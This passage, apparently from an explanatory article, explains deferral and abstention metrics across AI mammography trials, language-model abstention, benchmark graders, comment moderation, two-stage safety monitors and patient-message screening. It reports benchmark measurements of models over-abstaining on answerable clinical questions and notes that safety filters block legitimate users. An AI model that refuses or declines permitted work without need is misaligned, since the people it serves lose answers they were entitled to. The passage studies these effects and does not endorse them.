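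The cleared exams had 0.55 cancers per 1,000, compared with 21 per 1,000 in the exams that radiologists read. *TRUST* (2026) proposes an exact binomial method for bounding the cancer rate among exams that an AI dismisses. For 11 cancers in 19,917 cleared exams, an exact 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.0 per 1,000. This interval accounts for sampling error but not for cancers that the standard readers also missed.

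That limitation may matter for tomosynthesis, an X-ray method that builds up a layered image of the breast. Tomosynthesis exams accounted for 9 of the 11 missed cancers but fewer than half of the cleared exams. That is about 1 missed cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 cleared mammograms. The AI may be worse at reading tomosynthesis, or, if tomosynthesis makes cancers easier for people to see, the standard readers may have found more of the cancers the AI missed there.

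OncoDaily reports that the paired design could not assess interval cancers. A woman goes for tests if either strategy flags her, so both strategies missed any cancer that surfaces later. Counting these cancers therefore cannot show which strategy is safer, but it would correct the sensitivities. The AI strategy found 90% of the 252 known cancers, and standard reading found 79%. If another 50 cancers appeared before the next screening, these figures would fall to 75% and 66%. Follow-up could also show how many of the later cancers the AI had cleared, which would add to the 11 already known.

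### MASAI: one reader instead of two

A randomized trial can compare interval cancers because each woman gets only one strategy. MASAI, the Swedish trial that Gommers and colleagues report, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening supported by AI (again Transpara) or to standard double reading. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

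Every exam in MASAI had at least one human reader. The AI decided only how many people would read each exam, so coverage, as the term is used in the running example, was zero. The trial therefore supports replacing the second reader on low-risk exams, but it did not test clearing those exams without a human reader.

Keeping one radiologist on the lower-scoring exams could matter a good deal. In Norwegian screening data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and to 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the exams with the other 13% of cancers found at screening, and a program that left those exams unread would have missed those cancers. AITIC could leave exams unread and miss fewer cancers because it cleared only exams scoring 7 or lower.

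| Result | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 338 / 420 = 80.5% | 262 / 355 = 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's margin allowed an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening was narrowly noninferior. The result does not establish the "12% reduction" in ecancer's report, because the interval includes effects from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

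The sensitivities also need careful interpretation. Randomization should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group, with 76 more found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have had undetected counterparts in the control group that had not yet caused symptoms. These would be missing from the control group's denominator, making its sensitivity look too high. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to treatment without benefit. Later screening rounds could help distinguish these explanations, because slow-growing cancers that standard reading missed should start to turn up in the control group.

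### What each design can reveal

| Design | Cancers that the AI clears but radiologists can see | Cancers that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on past exams | Visible if the original readers found them | Visible only if the data include later diagnoses |
| Paired trial | Visible one by one, because radiologists read every exam | Visible only with follow-up, which cannot compare the strategies |
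| Randomized trial with follow-up | Mixed in with other interval cancers | Counted separately for each strategy |

A paired trial is a more efficient way to find an AI's mistakes on cleared exams than a randomized trial. AITIC identified 11 such missed cancers, which researchers can now examine for common features. In a randomized trial of the same strategy, nobody would have read those exams, and the cancers would have been found gradually, mixed in with many others that no reader could have seen on the exams.

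The 11 cancers amount to 0.35 per 1,000 women screened. If they had all become interval cancers, they would have added about 20% to the rate in MASAI's control group, which equals MASAI's entire non-inferiority margin. Even an increase of that size would be hard to measure in a trial with only 175 interval cancers. The extra cancers that the AI strategy found might also offset it, and only a randomized comparison can show the net effect.

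Much larger trials would give more precise estimates. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports on a study meant to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If it had two equal groups and interval cancers were as common as in MASAI's control group, it could estimate the ratio of the groups' interval cancer rates to within about 11%, compared with roughly 30% in MASAI. That could settle whether unread exams are safe only if some women in the trial have their exams cleared without a reader.

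Longer follow-up helps in every study design, but it cannot find all missed cancers. Some grow too slowly to appear within two years, and women who leave a screening program may be diagnosed elsewhere. To determine whether the AI, a radiologist or the limits of the image were responsible for an interval cancer, reviewers need the AI's original score and a second look at the old mammogram, as in the Swedish review of 429 cases.

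More sensitive scans can reveal some missed cancers sooner. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, women with negative mammograms but a high AI risk score could receive an MRI. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among those who had the scan. But the trial selected women with high AI risk scores, so its results don't measure how many cancers occur among women the AI would clear. To estimate that number, a program would have to offer MRI to a random sample of women with low scores. At AITIC's rate of 0.55 known cancers per 1,000 cleared exams, it would need to scan about 1,800 of these women to find one cancer.

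## Language models and content filters that abstain or escalate

A language model can decline a question, an automated grader can pass a doubtful case to a person, and a message filter can send a message to a moderator. The counts used for medical classifiers apply to all three with small changes. A factual question usually has no positive or negative class, so its outcomes are right, wrong and declined. The answered questions count as the accepted cases when calculating coverage and selective risk. But when a chatbot declines, there is often no reviewer, so the user gets no answer.

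### Why accuracy on attempted questions rewards silence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of two models whose ranking depends on the metric used. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

| Score | Model answering 5% | Model answering 80% | A declined question counts as |
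|---|---:|---:|---|
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 99% | 90% | Nothing |
| Accuracy on all questions | 4.95% | 72% | Wrong |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers among all questions) | 0.05% | 8% | Right |
| Accuracy minus hallucination rate | 4.9% | 64% | Halfway between |

Measuring accuracy only on attempted questions rewards abstaining, because a model can raise its score by declining any question it is less likely to get right than its average. A model with 90% accuracy would raise its expected score by withholding an answer that had an 85% chance of being right, and it would have the best chance of a perfect score if it answered only the easiest question.

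Zhang and colleagues object that none of the four scores shows which model is better at choosing what to decline. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The hallucination rate is a generalized risk, so even declining questions at random would lower it.

Published factuality results can leave the denominator unclear. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers. But the agent's accuracy of 91.4% and hallucination rate of 7.9% add up to 99.3%, so they appear to be shares of all questions, with 0.7% declined. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the two rates add up to 98.6%. With so few questions declined, the choice of denominator hardly matters, but readers can also learn almost nothing from these results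 about how well the agent abstains.

### Risk at matched coverage

Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of making a model abstain. Abstention training teaches the model when to decline, which gives each trained model one fixed coverage. Selective answering applies a referral threshold to an unchanged model, so it can reach any coverage. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions, then compare their selective risks.

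They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory. Another language model graded the answers. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and question set for three training methods. R-Tuning trains a model on examples labeled "I don't know". TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. In the last two columns, confidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Average coverage is calculated from the published figures.

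| Training method | Average coverage | Its selective risk | Starting model with a threshold | Accuracy-trained model with a threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

At matched coverage, TruthRL does 4.5 points better than a simple threshold on the starting model, while R-Tuning does 4.2 points worse. Their own risks are closer, at 26.9% for TruthRL and 29.0% for R-Tuning, but R-Tuning answers fewer questions, which should make a low risk easier to achieve.

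To find out where TruthRL's advantage comes from, Zhang and colleagues split the risk at coverage *c* into parts:

risk = *r* / *c* − *g* − *d* × (1 − *c*) / *c*.

Here *r* is the starting model's error rate on all questions. The answering gain, *g*, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *d* is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong. If training doesn't change the answers themselves, *g* is zero, and the equation is a rearrangement of the one that recovers the error rate among deferred cases.

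Of the answers withheld using a crude confidence measure, the average probability the model gave to its own words, 59% would have been wrong. The figure was 85% with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, about the same as TruthRL's 84%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, a net gain of about 5 per 100 questions answered. A weakness of this analysis is that *d* depends on what the starting model would have said, so if training teaches a model an answer and the model still declines the question, the formula counts that as a good abstention.

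Zhang and colleagues then trained models purely for accuracy and added a threshold afterwards, with the results shown in the last column of the table. Averaged over three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the threshold method's risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. But this average advantage came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower on average. The threshold has a clearer advantage in controlling coverage. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, whereas a threshold can produce any coverage without retraining.

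### The right number of abstentions on the wrong questions

A model can defer about as often as it should and still defer the wrong questions. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*) trained models to choose, before answering, whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. One model chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems and was able to solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. About 11% of all the problems must have been ones it attempted but could not solve, and about 10% ones it handed on but could have solved. Random choices at the same rate would have been right about 71% of the time.

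Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded, so a model could correctly decide to attempt a problem and still get it wrong. They also retested each model after training, because training a model to assess itself can damage its other skills. The simplest training method left one model with 13% of its original mathematics performance. Scoring that model against its original labels would have counted it as right when it chose to attempt problems it could no longer solve.

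Evaluators also need to separate abstention from an answer of "not enough evidence". *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six language models on scientific claims. A system could label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, or abstain if its confidence was low. An answer of "not enough evidence" counts towards coverage and can be right or wrong, while an abstention lowers coverage. Accuracy differed only modestly between models, while abstaining on low-confidence cases reduced risk substantially at moderate coverage.

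Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, treat abstention as the right answer to some questions. Their benchmark has 750 cases based on real hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. An AI system searches the record and answers "yes", "no", "indeterminate" for lack of data or "indeterminate" because the evidence is medically ambiguous. Two error rates describe its abstentions:

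- Over-commitment is the share of indeterminate cases in which the system answers "yes" or "no".
- Over-abstention is the share of cases with a definite answer in which the system answers "indeterminate".

A system that always abstained would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, so neither is useful alone. The published percentages imply that 150 cases were indeterminate and 600 had a definite answer. The table converts the percentages to counts for five of the 16 systems tested.

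| System | Accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 58 / 150 = 38.7% | 46 / 600 = 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 48 / 150 = 32.0% | 63 / 600 = 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 32 / 150 = 21.3% | 67 / 600 = 11.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 59 / 150 = 39.3% | 99 / 600 = 16.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 83 / 150 = 55.3% | 63 / 600 = 10.5% |

All 16 systems over-committed at a higher rate than they abstained needlessly, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the systems abstain too little. But seven systems, including Claude Opus 5, made more needless abstentions than unjustified commitments in total, because definite cases were four times as common as cases that called for abstention. Claude Opus 5 abstained on about 165 cases, slightly more than the 150 that warranted it, but like the mathematics model, it often chose the wrong ones. The counts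 don't show how often each error would occur in a hospital, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. The rates carry over better, for the same reason that sensitivity does.

One case shows why a confidence threshold might not fix over-commitment. A patient with liver disease might have had an abdominal infection, but nobody had done the fluid test that would confirm it or rule it out. Thirteen of the 16 systems still gave a definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Six of those answers would have passed a referral threshold of 90%.

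### Graders that pass disagreements to people

The correct answers in CliniCARE-Bench themselves came from a system that defers. Three AI models judged each case using detailed criteria written by clinicians, and the majority answer became the label. All three models agreed on 556 cases, and two of the three agreed on another 183. The remaining 11 cases, which received three different answers, went to clinicians, so the automated graders had a coverage of 98.5%.

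Clinicians then checked a sample of the labels. They agreed with all 46 unanimous labels but only 18 of 24 majority labels. At that rate, they would dispute about 46 of the 183 majority labels, though with such a small sample the number could plausibly be from 18 to 85. The two best systems in the benchmark are only about four cases apart, so disputed labels could easily change their order. Sending all 183 majority-label cases to clinicians would have increased their workload from 11 cases to 194.

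The check is also weaker than it looks, because the clinicians read the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves, so they could not easily notice evidence that all three models had missed. Two of the three graders, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the systems tested, which may have raised their scores.

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, uses two automated graders and sends the cases on which they disagree to a person. Another person then reviews the combined set to remove prompts wrongly marked as harmful. Disagreement is a practical signal of doubt, but it misses cases where both graders make the same mistake. An evaluator can estimate how often that happens by checking a random sample of the cases on which the graders agree.

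### Moderation with a fixed amount of review

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a way to score comment filters whose moderators can read only a fixed share of comments. The filter ranks all the comments, sends the top share α to moderators and decides the rest. The measure assumes that moderators label every comment correctly, which gives

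combined accuracy = filter accuracy + α × review efficiency.

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the filter would have got wrong. In the running example, α is 10% and review efficiency is 34.6%, so combined accuracy is 94.7% + (10% × 34.6%), or about 98.2%. If reviewers make no mistakes, the only remaining errors are among accepted cases, so combined accuracy equals 100% minus generalized risk.

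If reviewers are assumed to be perfect, sending them more cases can never make the result worse. Even sending them a random tenth of cases would raise accuracy in the example from 94.7% to 95.2%. The assumption also leaves out the positives that reviewers miss. If reviewers missed 8 of the 80 deferred positives and raised false alarms on 46 of the 920 deferred negatives, combined accuracy would fall only from 98.2% to 97.6%, but the number of missed positives would rise from 6 to 14.

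Human moderators make mistakes. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared human reviewers with AI models on content that advertisers want to avoid. In one category, the reviewers found 96% of the relevant items and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 95%. In two other categories, Gemini models matched or exceeded the reviewers' recall. These figures are for a general set of items, not the ones a filter would defer.

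Kivlichan and colleagues used their measures to compare sending reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores with sending them those with scores closest to 0.5. They trained filters on comments from Wikipedia discussions, 9.6% of which were toxic, and also tested them on comments from news sites, about 2.5% of which were toxic. Reviewers could take between 0.1% and 20% of comments.

Sending reviewers the most uncertain comments generally worked better than sending the most toxic-looking ones and could raise review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, the choice between these strategies mattered more than the choice of filter. Sending the most toxic-looking comments became more efficient when reviewers could take a large share, because false alarms outnumbered misses. However, that strategy mainly removes false alarms and may leave more toxic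 comments undetected, which neither review efficiency nor combined accuracy shows.

Like ordinary accuracy, combined accuracy can be misleading when positives are rare. On the news comments, a filter that called everything harmless would be about 97.5% accurate before any review. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer a version of the metric based on AUC. They left tests with real moderators to future work.

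The measure also ranks a finished collection of comments, whereas a live filter must decide on each one as it arrives. A threshold that sends 10% of comments to moderators on an average day may send far more during a news event, and the moderators' capacity doesn't grow to match.

If the reviewer is a larger model, capacity is less of a problem, but each escalation takes time and computing power. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a small filter with an 8-billion-parameter model. Raising the share of user prompts sent to the larger model from 43% to 62% increased the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 77.4 to 81.1.

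More escalation doesn't always help. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a filter that escalates messages whose scores fall in a band around its cut-off. Widening the band barely changed F1 on four of five data sets. On the fifth, which covered toxic messages, the cut-off was 0.15 instead of about 0.5, and the wider band escalated most messages. F1 can also stay the same when missed messages and false alarms change in opposite directions, so an unchanged F1 doesn't show that the miss rate stayed the same.

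### When a message has to be flagged twice

Some filters block a message only if two stages both flag it. The first is usually fast and flags generously, and the second examines what the first has flagged. Suppose that the first stage flags 380 of 400 harmful messages, or 95%, and the second confirms 323 of those 380, or 85%. The whole filter catches 323 of 400:

0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81.

Of the 77 missed messages, the first stage lets through 20 and the second lets through 57. Reporting only the second stage's recall would overstate the system's recall by 4 percentage points.

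Multiplying the two rates gives the exact share caught only if the second rate is measured on the harmful messages that the first stage flagged. If the second stage would instead flag 85% of all 400 harmful messages, the system could catch anywhere from 80% to 85% of them, depending on how many both stages miss. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI systems for security testing, states that when the stages' errors are independent, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. Stages with false-positive rates of 10% and 5%, for example, would together block 0.5% of harmless messages.

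*Agentic Security* warns that two stages built from the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs. These shared errors raise the combined sensitivity above the product of the two stages' sensitivities, because the second stage more often confirms the harmful messages that the first one found. But they also leave more false alarms, because the second stage is more likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

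If either stage can block a message alone, a harmful message gets through only when both stages miss it. With independent errors, the two stages above would then miss 5% × 15%, or 0.75%, of harmful messages. A reader therefore needs to know how the stages are connected before combining their miss rates.

### What AI companies report about their safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection: safety training, classifiers that can interrupt an answer, and a monitor that scans some conversations in real time. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the monitor has two stages. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a reasoning model then assesses them. The monitor's overall recall would be the share of harmful conversations that the first stage flags, multiplied by the share of those that the second stage also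 flags.

OpenAI's published figures for its reasoning model aren't enough to calculate the false negative rate among deferred cases. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* lists F1 scores of 82.8% and 81.3% for OpenAI's internal safety reasoner on two public data sets. An F1 of 82.8% is compatible with any recall from 71% to 100%, depending on precision. The scores also cover whole data sets rather than only the conversations that a first stage would defer.

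In the introduction to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. This figure compares numbers of blocks, so it doesn't measure recall, the share of harmful activity that is blocked. A tenfold increase could come from raising recall from 5% to 50%, or partly from blocking more harmless requests. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience legitimate users.

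The card also reports safety rates with very different denominators. On challenging conversations about hate, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided disallowed output 98.2% of the time and failed 1.8% of the time. In a simulation of ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. The 1.8% failure rate is about 200 times the harassment rate, mainly because OpenAI built the hate test from cases that earlier models had handled poorly. OpenAI also ran that test without the surrounding safeguards, so it measures the model alone.

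Secondary reports can omit the denominator of a rate. The technology site Nerds Chalk reports a 98.7% "block rate" for a monitor on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models without stating which conversations the percentage covers. The rate could be very different for test conversations written by specialists than for harmful conversations in ordinary use.

OpenAI's measure of when an agent asks for permission has a clearer denominator. In the ChatGPT agent tests, "confirmation recall" is the share of relevant actions for which the agent first asked the user to confirm. It was 91.0% overall and 100% for financial transactions, though OpenAI believes flaws in the test made the overall figure too low. Asking for confirmation is a form of deferral, so this measure is incomplete without a figure for unnecessary requests. An agent that asked before every action would score 100%, and its users might soon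 start approving requests without reading them.

### Screening patients' messages for emergencies

*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians labeled each message without seeing the filters' answers and found that 165 (8.2%) described a hazard, such as a possible overdose or a heart problem.

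The researchers set a target of at least 80% for both sensitivity and specificity for a filter working without clinicians. None of the 13 single tools, 217 combinations by voting or averaging, or 156 two-stage filters reached it. The best balanced single tool had 59.4% sensitivity and 59.2% specificity, and the best combination had 68.5% and 57.5%.

A second target required a sensitivity of at least 80%, regardless of specificity, with clinicians reading every flagged message. The table below shows two arrangements that met this target. Its last column is calculated from the published counts.

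| Arrangement | Messages flagged | Hazards flagged | Hazards among messages not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A simple word-based classifier with a low cut-off | 72.9% | 141 / 165 = 85.5% | 24 of 542 = 4.4% |
| Any message flagged by at least two of the 13 tools | 87.8% | 155 / 165 = 93.9% | 10 of 244 = 4.1% |

Catching 85.5% of hazards is less impressive given that the classifier flagged 72.9% of messages. Flagging that many at random would catch about 72.9% of hazards, or 120, so the classifier adds about 21. The messages it clears are still about half as likely to contain a hazard as the average message. Basu and colleagues also chose this setting based on its results on the test messages, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

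Both sensitivities are calculated as if clinicians catch every hazard sent to them, an assumption Kivlichan and colleagues also made. With the first arrangement, the whole system's sensitivity would fall below 80% if clinicians missed more than about 6% of those hazards. They would have to find the hazards in a queue where nine in ten messages are harmless.

On their own, the general-purpose language models missed most of the 165 hazards. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49, GPT-5.5 flagged 53 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 3. They returned only a yes or no, so the researchers could not lower a score cut-off to catch more. On 41 test messages written by physicians, Claude found 81.5% of hazards, and 100% when given similar labeled examples. On the real messages, adding such examples lowered its sensitivity from 29.7% to 21.8%.

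The study's two stages did not err independently. If they had, requiring both Claude and GPT-5.5 to flag a message would have caught about 16 hazards and raised about 32 false alarms. Instead, it caught 39 hazards and raised about 167 false alarms. GPT-5.5 confirmed most of the hazards Claude had found, but it also repeated about 70% of Claude's 237 false alarms. *Agentic Security* suggests using a different provider's model for the second stage, but here that was not enough to make the errors independent.
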